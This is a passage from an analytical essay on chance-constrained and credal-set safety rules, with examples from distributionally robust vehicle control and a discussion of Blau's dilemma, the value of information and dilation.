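The rest of the problem differs, because a guardrail passes or blocks one proposed action, while a controller chooses from a continuum of steering angles and speeds and has an objective to optimise. Long, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Stable Control Synthesis for Uncertain System Models*, minimise the deviation from an existing controller's command, so that the safety program interferes no more than it has to. Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model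 Predictive Control*, minimise the highest expected cost over the credal set. This is Gamma-maximin with costs in place of utilities, so their planner uses the threshold rule to determine which paths are allowed and Gamma-maximin to pick one of them.

Control engineers also tend to build the credal set from data instead of listing rival models. Mistakes in the set matter more here than for a guardrail, because an optimiser looking for the permitted path that best meets its objective will often end up right at the limit, and will tend to select paths whose risk the set understates.

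### How much room to leave

Suppose a vehicle has to pass a stationary obstacle. The error in its estimated sideways position has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The planner has to leave a margin m between the estimated position and the point of contact, wide enough that the upper probability of the error reaching m is at most the tolerance, 0.01.

If the engineer knows the errors are Gaussian, the credal set has one member and a margin of about 23 cm is enough. If the engineer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the set contains every distribution with those values, and the required margin is about 99 cm.

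The larger figure comes from Cantelli's inequality, which is easy to derive. Let X be the error towards the obstacle and σ its standard deviation, and take any constant c ≥ 0. If X is at least m, then (X + c)² is at least (m + c)². By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. The mean of (X + c)² is σ² + c², so:

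$$P(X \ge m) \le \frac{\sigma^2 + c^2}{(m + c)^2}$$

This holds for every c, and the right side is smallest when c = σ²/m. Substituting that value gives Cantelli's inequality:

$$P(X \ge m) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + m^2}$$

Setting the right side equal to ε and solving for the margin gives:

$$m = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

With ε = 0.01 the square root is √99, or about 9.95.

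No smaller margin would satisfy the rule. Suppose the error is 99.5 cm towards the obstacle with probability 0.01 and 1 cm away from it otherwise. This distribution has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so it belongs to the credal set, and it would cause a collision 1% of the time at any margin up to 99.5 cm. For every smaller margin, a similar distribution would cause collisions more often than the limit allows. A satellite receiver that occasionally picks up a signal reflected from a building could produce errors a little like these, although the distributions look contrived.

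Between the two cases, the engineer may know that the errors are unimodal, meaning that their density rises to a single peak and then falls. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems* (2023) uses this assumption to keep vehicles apart. It relies on the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which applies to margins of more than about 1.29 standard deviations. If the margin is λ standard deviations, the inequality is:

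$$P(X \ge \lambda\sigma) \le \frac{4}{9(\lambda^2 + 1)}$$

This is Cantelli's bound multiplied by four ninths, and it reduces the margin to about 66 cm. The table also gives the margin for two other tolerances.

| Tolerance | Gaussian errors | Unimodal errors | Only mean and standard deviation known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 cm | 28 cm | 44 cm |
| 0.01 | 23 cm | 66 cm | 99 cm |
| 0.001 | 31 cm | 211 cm | 316 cm |

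Under the Gaussian assumption, cutting the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.001 adds less than 15 cm to the required clearance, while the same change in the last column adds well over two and a half metres. So someone who picks a tolerance without looking at the credal set has little idea how strict the rule will be.

A distance of 99 cm is too conservative if the errors really are Gaussian, since the probability of a collision is then around 10⁻²³. But if the engineer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the upper probability of a collision at 23 cm is about 0.16, sixteen times the tolerance. The right distance therefore depends on whether anybody has looked for rare, large errors. A short record isn't enough to rule them out, because a fault that occurs once in a hundred measurements has a 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred of them.

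### Sets around a nominal distribution

Another way to build a credal set is to start with a nominal distribution, usually a best estimate, and include every distribution within a certain distance of it. The result depends heavily on how one measures distance.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, defines a credal set as all distributions within a total variation distance r of the nominal one. As long as harm is possible at all, some distribution in this set gives it a probability r higher than the nominal distribution does, or a probability of one if the sum would exceed that. For any tolerance below one, the threshold rule therefore becomes:

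$$\hat{P}(H) \le \varepsilon - r$$

Here P̂ is the nominal distribution. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a radius of 0.003, the nominal probability of harm can be at most 0.007.

Once r exceeds ε, the right side is negative and no action that could possibly do harm is permitted, not even a careful path. According to the survey, most of the literature uses a narrower set of distributions, excluding any that give a positive probability to something the nominal distribution rules out. With that set, when r exceeds ε, the only actions permitted are those whose nominal probability of harm is exactly zero.

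A radius this large is easy to reach. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, looked for the smallest total variation set containing 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. Its radius was 0.24. With a tolerance of 0.01, which they describe as typical in control, the permitted nominal risk was zero.

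The 25 distributions differ far too little to justify this. A margin of 5.7 units keeps the risk below 0.01 under any normal distribution in that range, so a planner that tested the 25 one by one would have plenty of permitted actions. The problem comes from the other distributions in the set. A radius of 0.24 allows 24% of the probability to be moved anywhere, including into the obstacle.

Heinlein and colleagues recommend a set based on the ratio of probabilities. It contains every distribution that gives no event more than M times its nominal probability. The threshold rule then requires the nominal probability of harm to be at most ε/M, which is always above zero. For the same 25 distributions, M was 2.05 and the permitted nominal risk was 0.0049. This is a large improvement for rare events, but the choice of nominal distribution becomes important, because if it gives a particular failure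 zero probability, so does every other distribution in the set.

Many control engineers prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart outcomes are. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. The nominal distribution normally gives equal weight to each recorded sample.

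Hota and colleagues work out what the threshold rule requires for such a set. Take the fraction ε of the samples that come closest to causing a collision, and find their average distance from the unsafe region. If the radius of the set is θ, the plan passes when:

$$\text{average distance of the nearest } \varepsilon \text{ share} \ge \frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}$$

Raising the probability of a collision to ε requires probability ε in the unsafe region, and moving the nearest samples there takes the least work. That work is ε times their average distance from the region. If it is more than θ, no distribution in the set has a collision probability as high as ε.

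With 1,000 recorded errors and a tolerance ε of 0.01, only the ten samples nearest to collision count. Their average distance from contact must be at least the radius divided by ε, so a radius of 0.1 cm requires 10 cm and a radius of 0.5 cm requires 50 cm. A small increase in the radius can therefore rule out a route. Samples that already collide count as distance zero and lower the average. *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2021) splits this requirement into two parts. The plan must satisfy the ordinary chance constraint under the nominal distribution, and breaking that constraint must require moving the distribution by more than the radius.

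A Wasserstein set doesn't cause the total refusal that a total variation set can, if the vehicle has room to move away. The vehicle can always pass by keeping further from the obstacle, because the samples would then have to be moved further to produce a collision. Under total variation, extra distance makes no difference to r, because moving probability by a centimetre counts the same as moving it by a kilometre.

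### Confidence in a set built from data

A credal set built from data may fail to contain the true distribution. Mark and Liu (2020), in *Stochastic MPC with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints*, choose the radius of a Wasserstein set so that the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β, and their guarantee that the vehicle satisfies its constraints holds only with that confidence. For a fixed β, the radius shrinks as the amount of data grows, so more data usually permits more actions. Under a chance constraint, however, new information can make the best available plan worse, even if it takes no effort to obtain.

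This adds a second probability of error, β, to the tolerance ε. If the set does not contain the true distribution, nothing limits the probability of harm. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the overall probability of harm on one trip could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, almost six times ε. To keep the total below 0.01, the engineer could set both ε and β to 0.005, which requires a wider set and a stricter limit.

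Adding the two can also hide a difference between them. If the set is right, a tolerance of 0.01 means that at most about one trip in a hundred ends in harm. But an error in the set is present on every trip, for every vehicle that uses it. This difference should matter to a manufacturer of a million cars, even though it may not matter to the owner of one.

Börve and colleagues tested a learned credal set in a simulated road crossing. An automated vehicle and a human driver each approach from 15 metres away at 20 km/h. The human will either brake or drive through, with probabilities that depend on how soon each vehicle will arrive. The planner plans six seconds ahead with a tolerance of 0.1, and a violation means coming within a metre of the other vehicle. The planner can learn the human's probabilities from earlier observations, and its credal set contains every distribution close enough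 to the learned one.

| Planner | Observations | Expected cost | Crosses before the human | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against every possible decision | none | 188.55 | 1.71% | 0% |
| Learned credal set | 1,000 | 45.32 | 50.00% | about 0% |
| Learned credal set | 1 million | 30.50 | 50.31% | 0.12% |
| Learned credal set | 1 billion | 24.36 | 55.90% | 1.22% |
| Knows the true distribution | none needed | 18.85 | 58.76% | 2.92% |

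The planner in the top row avoids violations in every possible future, however improbable, as the threshold rule requires when the credal set contains every distribution. The planner in the bottom row uses an ordinary chance constraint, which is the same rule with only one distribution in the credal set. The experiment therefore shows how the rule behaves as the credal set shrinks from every distribution to one.

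The criticism that the rule is too conservative clearly holds in the top row, where the vehicle almost always gives way and the cost is ten times that of the best plan. It is much less convincing in the second row, where a thousand observations removed about three quarters of the cost while violations stayed near zero. A billion observations, which are out of reach for most purposes, would lower the cost by only another 21 units.

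Even the planner that was given the true distribution used less than a third of its tolerance. Its credal set had only one member, so a wide set can't be the reason. The way Börve and colleagues calculate risk is probably part of the explanation. They add up the risks at all the points in the plan and replace the sharp line between safe and unsafe with a smooth curve that lies above it. Both steps overstate the probability of a violation.

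Their formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Their formula gives a guaranteed confidence that the set contains the true distribution in a given situation, and this can't exceed about 69% with a million observations or 94% with a billion. With a thousand, it gives no guarantee. Börve and colleagues suspect that their bounds are excessively conservative, and a tighter proof could well support smaller sets and higher confidence. For now, the second row is evidence that the method works well in this simulation, but it doesn't prove that the method is safe.

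### Risk over many steps

A vehicle has to avoid collisions throughout its trip. Controllers divide the trip into short steps, and limiting the probability of a collision at each step differs from limiting it over the whole trip.

By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. An engineer who wants a total risk of at most 0.01 over 100 steps can therefore allow 0.0001 at each step. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems* (2022) also replaces one constraint on the whole path with many separate ones.

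How much splitting the risk budget widens the safety margin depends on the credal set. In the vehicle example, cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 widens the Gaussian margin from 23 cm to 37 cm. If the engineer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the same cut widens the margin from 99 cm to 10 metres, which is too wide for almost any road.

Boole's inequality gives away very little if the errors at different steps are independent. The total risk over T steps is then:

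$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If failures at different steps are independent, a risk of 0.0001 at each of 100 steps gives a total risk of 0.00995, just below the 0.01 bound from Boole's inequality. If the engineer doesn't split the budget and allows a risk of 0.01 at each step, the total can reach 0.096 after ten steps. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies chance constraints to single outputs of AI models, so the total risk over a whole deployment can likewise exceed the limit set for each answer.

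But position errors often persist. If a badly calibrated sensor shifts every estimate by the same amount for the whole trip, a vehicle that clears the obstacle at one step is likely to clear it at the next. In the extreme case, where the error never changes and the margin stays the same, a tolerance of 0.01 per step also gives a total risk of 0.01, and dividing the budget by a hundred is far too strict. An engineer who knows nothing about how the errors depend on one another has to use the full sum of the per-step risks, for the same reason as the command monitor in Solko-Breslin and colleagues' redaction example.

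Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *U-OBCA*, simulated a car parking in a tight space while another obstacle moves past. Their planner limits the probability of a collision separately for each step and each obstacle. They tested each plan 1,000 times with random errors in all the uncertain positions, and counted a run as a failure if the car collided at any of the 100 steps.

| Limit per step and obstacle | Cost | Runs without a collision |
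|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37.18 | 97.1% |
| 0.1 | 10.54 | 87.0% |
| No chance constraint | 10.32 | 1.4% |

Collisions occurred in 2.9% of runs with a limit of 0.01 and in 13% with a limit of 0.1. Treating these per-step limits as limits for the whole manoeuvre would therefore underestimate the risk. Both figures are still far below the upper bound from Boole's inequality, which for a single obstacle and a limit of 0.01 already reaches 1 over 100 steps. They are lower because the car is close to an obstacle for only part of the manoeuvre and the planner's calculation is conservative.

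The costs provide a rough test of the objection that the rule ignores benefits. Wang and colleagues count one unit of cost for each second of parking time, plus penalties for steering effort and for missing the final position. Adding the looser limit raises the cost by 0.22 units and prevents most of the collisions, a tradeoff that seems hard to object to.

The stricter limit adds another 26.64 units of delay, because the car now waits for the moving obstacle to go by instead of passing ahead of it. It also lowers the share of runs with a collision by about ten percentage points. The extra caution is worth it if a collision is at least as bad as a delay of 264 units, or about four and a half minutes. Most drivers would consider even a scraped door worse than that. The limit gave a sensible result here even though the planner did not compare delay with collisions. With a different layout,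 the same limit could have caused delay that far outweighed the harm it prevented.

### Running out of permitted actions

A moving vehicle can reach a position where the threshold rule forbids every action. Suppose it travels at 20 km/h and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs about 3.1 metres to stop. If it is 2 metres from a gap when it detects that the gap is too narrow, it can neither pass through nor stop in time. A test that covered only the next fraction of a second might have permitted every move that brought it there.

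Control engineers use the term recursive feasibility for the property that prevents this. It means that if a permitted plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. The property matters because most of these controllers use model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures where the vehicle is, and plans again. Each new plan has to satisfy the constraint from wherever the last one left the vehicle.

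The usual solution is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a group of states in which a simple backup controller can keep satisfying the constraints indefinitely. For a car, this could mean standing still at the side of the road. At the next step, the controller may find a better plan, but it always has a permitted one because it can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one move by the backup controller at the end. The test therefore includes the default action, since the vehicle may enter the gap only if it could still reach safety afterwards.

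The argument assumes that disturbances have a maximum size. Gaussian disturbances have no maximum, so a gust of wind could in principle push the vehicle to a position from which no permitted plan exists. Mark and Liu (2022), in *Recursively Feasible Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Additive Disturbances*, avoid this by letting the new plan start from the measured position, the position the previous plan predicted, or any point between them. A solution always exists from the predicted position, but the planner may then be checking its limit from somewhere other than the vehicle's actual position. Feedback pulls the vehicle back towards the plan, but the guarantee relies on an earlier prediction as well as the latest measurement.

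Zheng, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control*, go further and remove the limit. Their controller adds to its cost function a penalty for breaking a constraint, and minimises the worst expected total over a Wasserstein set. The problem then always has a solution, but the controller no longer follows the threshold rule, because a large enough reduction in the rest of the cost function can outweigh a violation. Setting the penalty very high makes this rare, though someone still has to choose the penalty, and one attraction of a limit was that it avoided this choice.

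One compromise is to apply the limit when some action satisfies it, and otherwise to choose the action with the smallest upper probability of harm, as the operator of the faulty machine could. At 2 metres from the gap, though, every action may end in a collision, and the best one is presumably to brake hard and hit the obstacle slowly. Engineers need a measure of severity to identify that action, even if they don't use one anywhere else.

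### Reducing conservatism

Some of the caution in these controllers comes from sources other than the credal set, such as simplified geometry, and engineers can remove it without assuming anything more about the probabilities. Many planners treat vehicles and obstacles as circles or ellipses to make the calculations easier, but an ellipse drawn around a car covers a good deal of empty space. Wang and colleagues use the actual outlines instead. In the parking test, three planners that used ellipses found no permitted path.

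They also compared planners on a simulated wheelchair in 100 random corridors. Their planner succeeded in 97, while four ellipse-based planners succeeded in 82 to 84. It finished in 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 12.9 to 13.6 for the other four. More accurate shapes improved both safety and speed, though computation took slightly longer. A planner that ignored uncertainty was the quickest when it succeeded, but it succeeded in only 35 corridors.

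Engineers can also divide the risk budget unevenly without changing the limit on the whole trip. Suppose the total tolerance is 0.01 over 100 steps, and the risk is negligible in 95 of them because the vehicle is far from the obstacle. The planner can give almost the whole budget to the other five, or about 0.002 each instead of 0.0001. If the engineer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the margin drops from 10 metres to about 2.2 metres.

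The plans in Mark and Liu's 2022 paper also use feedback, specifying how later commands will respond to the disturbances that have occurred by then. If a planner ignored these corrections, its predicted errors would accumulate with each step, and it would need wider margins near the end of the plan.

Computational difficulty sometimes leads to a more cautious constraint. The exact robust constraint for a Wasserstein set is NP-hard, so the time to solve it may grow explosively with the size of the problem. Hota and colleagues, like Long and colleagues, therefore replace it with a limit on conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst outcomes. This constraint is easier to solve, is strictly more cautious, and takes some account of severity. For the vehicle with Gaussian errors, it would give a margin of about 27 cm instead of 23 cm.

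The remaining option is to shrink the credal set by assuming more, which is riskier. Long and colleagues warn that a chance constraint with a single known distribution can understate the risk if the distribution has changed by the time the controller is in use. The milder assumption that errors are unimodal cuts the margin from 99 cm to 66 cm, but it can also fail, because a receiver that sometimes picks up a reflected signal may have a second peak in its errors. Without this assumption, the upper probability of a collision at 66 cm is about 0.022, more than twice the tolerance.

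## When free information makes the rule do worse: Blau's dilemma

In ordinary decision theory, free information never makes decision-makers worse off on average, because they can ignore anything useless. Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good proved versions of this result, but it fails for chance constraints. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (R. A. Blau, 1974) gave an example where a better-informed planner ended up with a worse plan.

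Blau's example concerns two quantities. The expected value of sample information, EVSI, is the average improvement in the planner's objective from seeing some relevant data before choosing. The expected value of perfect information, EVPI, is the average improvement from learning the truth. In standard theory neither can be negative, and EVPI is at least as large as EVSI. Blau found the opposite:

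$$0 > \text{EVSI} > \text{EVPI}$$

Data made the objective worse, and perfect information made it even worse. Researchers argued over this result for more than a decade, mostly in *Management Science*. The result doesn't depend on a credal set, so a single known distribution is enough to follow it.

### A free test that costs two units

Suppose an action is worth 10 units and causes harm with probability 0.04. The tolerance is 0.05, so the threshold rule permits the action, and the operator expects a benefit of 10. The operator is then offered a free test. One time in five the result is bad, and the probability of harm is then 0.2. Otherwise the result is good and harm is impossible. The overall probability of harm is still 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

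If the operator applies the rule after the test, the rule forbids the action whenever the result is bad. The free test therefore lowers the expected benefit from 10 to 0.8 × 10 = 8. It also cuts the probability of harm from 0.04 to 0, but the objective includes only the benefit.

Perfect information lowers the operator's expected benefit less than this test does. The operator acts in the 96% of cases that are safe and expects a benefit of 9.6. Reproducing Blau's full ordering requires a weaker test. Suppose the test detects half of the harmful cases and never raises a false alarm. It gives a bad result with probability 0.02, and harm is then certain. After a good result, the probability of harm is 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, so the rule still permits the action and the expected benefit is 9.8. EVSI for this test is −0.2 and EVPI is −0.4.

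Perfect information does worse here because a tolerance for risk is useful only to an operator who is uncertain. For an operator who knows the outcome, the probability of harm is either zero or one, and the rule never permits an action when that probability is one. The weak test misses half of the harmful cases, and the operator still collects 10 units from each one it misses.

The general explanation uses the shape of one function. Let V(p) be the benefit the operator obtains when the probability of harm is p. A test replaces p with several new probabilities whose average is p. No test can lower the average benefit if V is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. For someone who maximises expected utility, V is always convex, because the expected utility of each action is a straight line in p and V is the highest of those lines. Under the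 threshold rule, V is 10 up to the tolerance and then drops to 0, and the drop breaks convexity:

$$V(0.04) = 10 \;>\; 0.8\,V(0) + 0.2\,V(0.2) = 8$$

### Limiting the whole policy in advance

Charnes and Cooper replied in 1975 with *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They split the dilemma into two parts: EVPI is below EVSI, and both are negative. They also complained that Blau had drawn broad conclusions from it about Bayesian and classical statistics without working them out. This complaint does not dispute Blau's arithmetic.

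Their own earlier work contains a better answer. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, point out that a chance constraint has two readings when the planner will observe something before acting. A policy specifies an action a(s) for each possible observation s. A total constraint limits the probability of harm from the policy as a whole, while a conditional constraint limits it separately after each observation:

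$$\text{total: } \sum_s P(s)\,P(H \mid s, a(s)) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{conditional: } P(H \mid s, a(s)) \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } s$$

The dilemma arises only under the conditional reading. Under a total constraint, the operator can act regardless of the test result. This policy has a 0.04 probability of harm, so it is within the limit, and the expected benefit stays at 10.

The same argument works for any test. Charnes and colleagues rank policies by how much information they use, from fixed plans that ignore every observation to "clairvoyant" ones that may depend on every uncertain quantity. Extra information adds policies without changing the total probability of harm of the existing ones, so the best permitted policy can't be worse. Chance constraints on the total probability therefore don't give information a negative value, though conditional ones can.

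Information can also be valuable under a total constraint. If the tolerance were 0.03, an operator without the test could act only three quarters of the time, chosen at random, for an expected benefit of 7.5. With the test, the operator could act after every good result and after a random three quarters of the bad ones. The probability of harm would still be 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.03, but the expected benefit would rise to 9.5.

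But with this repair, the rule is hard to call a safety rule. After a bad result the probability of harm is 0.2, four times the original tolerance of 0.05, yet under the policy the operator still acts. The problem is worse with perfect information, because the policy with the highest benefit is still to act every time, including the 4% of cases in which the operator knows that harm will follow.

The operator may also depart from the policy. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) discusses planners who draw up a full plan at the start and then solve the problem again at each later step. The plan is time-consistent if the later solutions agree with it. The policy here is not time-consistent, because an operator who reapplies the limit after a bad result will refuse to act. The total constraint therefore removes the dilemma only if the operator can make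 a binding commitment to the policy.

Charnes, Cooper and their colleague Gifford Symonds invented the method to schedule heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, and a total constraint suited that problem. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but bad enough weather could make this impossible, and had done so several times. The three wanted a way to express a policy that would hold almost always. If terrible weather was forecast, the company would know it was about to fall short, but the shortage would still be a misfortune. In the test example, however, the operator who acts after a bad result has chosen to take the risk.

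### Putting a price on harm

The sharpest criticism came from Hogan, Morris and Thompson's *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), which compared chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse. In the recourse approach, the planner does not limit the probability of failure but counts the expected cost of dealing with failures.

In the example, this means dropping the limit and subtracting C from the operator's utility if harm occurs. If C is 200, acting has an expected utility of 10 − 200p, which is at least zero exactly when p is at most 0.05. The operator then acts in the same cases that the threshold rule permits. The table shows the operator's expected utility under each approach. Only the last row includes the subtraction for harm.

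| Approach | No test | Test that finds half the harmful cases | Test with one bad result in five | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit applied after the test | 10 | 9.8 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Limit applied to the whole policy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harm priced at 200, no limit | 2 | 5.8 | 8 | 9.6 |

The operator takes the same actions in the top and bottom rows, and only the way the results are scored differs. In this case the paradox comes from using harm to decide what to do but leaving it out when judging the result.

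That answer is incomplete because the price of 200 comes from dividing the benefit by the tolerance, so it rises with the benefit, as the implied price of harm did for the faulty machine. Hogan, Morris and Thompson use Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence to argue that moving from recourse models to chance constraints loses much of the practical usefulness. In this example, a price of 200 gives the two problems the same solution, but it has an economic meaning only if the loss from harm is actually about 200.

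If harm is instead counted as a loss of 40, an operator without a limit will act even after a bad result, because 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. The same is true for any loss below 50. This repair therefore requires a defensible value for the loss, and a low one permits risks far above the old tolerance. Counting the loss while keeping the limit on each result doesn't always help either. With a loss of 40, the operator expects 8.4 without the test and 8 with it.

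Hogan, Morris and Thompson also looked at published applications and found little evidence that people used chance constraints with the necessary care. They concluded that the method was "seriously deficient" for modelling. In 1983, Charnes and Cooper argued in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* that their critics had wrongly analysed a simple artificial example and then used it to condemn the whole method. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called the point tangential and stood by their conclusions. The two sides were partly arguing about separate questions, since showing whether the method works when applied carefully doesn't settle whether engineers apply it that way.

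The debate then turned to whether a utility function could resolve the dilemma. Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) considered a planner who knows the general form of a distribution but not its parameters, and can observe a random sample before choosing. It used Bayesian methods to derive the value of the sample, first for recourse models and then for chance constraints.

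LaValle's *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) addressed the same question by comparing the best achievable results of chance-constrained problems under different assumptions about what the planner learns. LaValle's *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) objected that Jagannathan's utility function had replaced the chance-constrained problem with a different one. Free information doesn't make the result worse in the new problem, but this doesn't refute Blau's example. Jagannathan's own *Response* attributed to LaValle the claim that the utility function had to be linear in one of its terms, and gave a counterexample.

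LaValle's conclusion seems right regardless of who was right about linearity. The bottom row of the table has no dilemma, but it starts from 2 instead of 10 because it measures something else. If we keep the limit and measure only benefit, the benefit still falls from 10 to 8. Robert Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, also from 1987, used a numerical example of Jagannathan's to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

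Two decades later, Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, tried to make the utility approach easier for engineers. They begin by comparing a design that meets every safety requirement with just the required probability to one that costs a penny more and always meets them. An engineer who minimises cost under a chance constraint picks the cheaper design, perhaps without noticing the other. Bordley and Pollock warn that a court could hold the company liable if the cheaper design injured somebody.

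One proposal is to maximise the probability that a design both meets every requirement and performs well enough to achieve the project's overall goal. Suppose the operator always achieves the goal by acting without harm, never achieves it if harm occurs, and achieves it with probability 0.95 by waiting. Acting is then better than waiting whenever the probability of harm is below 0.05. The free test raises the probability of success from 0.96 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99, so the operator should want it.

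Bordley and Pollock point out that their method can never produce Blau's dilemma, because it is expected utility in another form. It appeals to engineers because they are used to estimating probabilities of success but not to writing down utility functions. Somebody still has to supply the 0.95, which serves the same purpose as a penalty for violations. Like the threshold rule, the method treats every violation as equally bad.

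### When benefit falls and harm rises

A defender of the limit can reply that the operator gave up 2 units of benefit in return for safety when there is only one action to consider, but not when there are several. Suppose the operator has three actions, and the test is again bad one time in five.

| Action | Benefit | Probability of harm after a good result | After a bad result | Before the test |
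|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Fast | 10.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Substitute | 9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Before the test, the rule permits the standard and substitute actions, and the operator picks the standard one for a benefit of 10. After a good result, which has probability 0.8, the rule also permits the fast action, and the operator picks it for a benefit of 10.1. After a bad result, the rule permits only the substitute, which has a benefit of 9. The expected benefit with the test is 0.8 × 10.1 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.88, and the probability of harm is 0.05.

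The free test has therefore lowered the benefit and raised the risk of harm from 0.04 to 0.05, which is worse for any positive weight on harm. This happens largely because the second criterion ignores any harm below the limit, as it did with the three valve settings.

Adding a modest penalty for harm to the second criterion fixes this without removing the limit. If the penalty is above 2, but not so high that refusing is better, the operator chooses the standard action after a good result and the substitute after a bad one. The probability of harm drops to 0.01 and the benefit to 9.8. This is better than having no test if the penalty is above about 6.7. An operator who is willing to set even a rough penalty can therefore keep the limit on each result and still gain from the test here, although the first example required a penalty of at least 50.

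### Dilation

In all these examples, the probability of harm rises after some test results and falls after others. This must happen with a single distribution, because the new probabilities average out to the old one. But with a credal set, the upper probability of harm can rise after every possible result.

Suppose somebody draws a ticket at random from 100 numbered tickets, and the action causes harm if the ticket matches a second number from 1 to 100. The operator knows that the second number is independent of the draw but knows nothing else about its distribution. Let qᵢ be the unknown probability that the second number is i. Before the operator sees the ticket, the probability of harm is:

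$$P(H) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \frac{1}{100}\, q_i = \frac{1}{100}$$

The unknown probabilities add up to one, so the probability of harm is exactly 0.01 under every distribution in the credal set. With a tolerance of 0.05, the rule permits the action.

Now the operator looks at the ticket, and it is number 17. The probability of harm is q₁₇, which could be anything from zero to one, so the upper probability of harm is 1 and the rule forbids the action. The same would have happened with any other ticket, so the operator knows before looking that the rule will forbid the action afterwards.

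Statisticians call this dilation. A set of possible observations dilates the event H if, for every observation b in it:

$$\underline{P}(H \mid b) < \underline{P}(H) \le \overline{P}(H) < \overline{P}(H \mid b)$$

In a 1993 paper, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out which credal sets are prone to dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) observe in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with Ramsey and Good's result, because the decision-maker's probabilities become less precise whatever the evidence turns out to be.

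Dilation requires a credal set that allows for some connection between the observation and the event. If the operator knew that the second number was equally likely to be any of the hundred, seeing the ticket would leave the probability of harm at 0.01. But the operator can't rule out that some numbers are much more likely than others, so the ticket might raise or lower that probability, and the operator can't tell which.

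The refusals also rely on a different distribution for each ticket. The rule forbids acting on ticket 17 because the second number might always be 17, and on ticket 52 because it might always be 52, but it can't always be both. Under any one distribution, at most 19 tickets can have a probability of harm above 0.05, since with 20 their probabilities would add up to more than one. Charnes and colleagues abandoned an earlier worst-case model of heating oil because it gave nature a "clairvoyant malevolence" that didn't fit the weather. The upper probability after the draw has the same flaw, because it treats the second number as though an enemy had picked it after seeing the ticket.

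Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider avoiding the problem by changing how people update a credal set or by restricting which credal sets are reasonable. In the ticket example, the first could mean keeping the probability at 0.01 after the draw. That works unless the operator later learns that low second numbers are more common, in which case it would have been foolish to discard the fact that the ticket was number 3. The second could mean excluding every distribution that gives any single number a probability above 0.05. The upper probability after the draw would then be 0.05, and the rule would permit the action for every ticket. But this would assume some knowledge of the second number, and the operator in the example starts with none.

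### Gamma-maximin and E-admissibility after the draw

Assigning harm a numerical disutility solved Blau's dilemma, but it doesn't solve this one if the operator uses Gamma-maximin. Suppose the action is worth 10 units of utility and harm subtracts 200. Before the draw, acting has an expected utility of 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 8 under every distribution. After the draw, its lower expected utility is 10 − 200 = −190, so the operator refuses, which is worth 0. An operator who foresees this would give up almost 8 units to avoid seeing the ticket.

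*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* shows that, under Gamma-maximin, free information can't have a negative value if the decision-maker can choose a policy in advance and the available policies include those that ignore the information. Its value can be negative if the decision-maker has to respond to what they learn. The operator who can commit to acting on any ticket keeps the 8 units. Committing in advance solves the problem in the same way as a total constraint, and it works for the threshold rule too, since the policy of acting on every ticket has an upper probability of harm of 0.01.

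In a 2004 comparison of Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility for choices made in sequence, Seidenfeld argued against Gamma-maximin because it can lead people to turn down free information. Under E-admissibility, an operator who sees ticket 17 may either act or refuse to act, because acting is best under every distribution with q₁₇ below 0.05 and refusing is best under the others. An operator who uses the same distribution throughout would act on at least 81 of the tickets and, by that distribution, do at least as well as by deciding before the draw.

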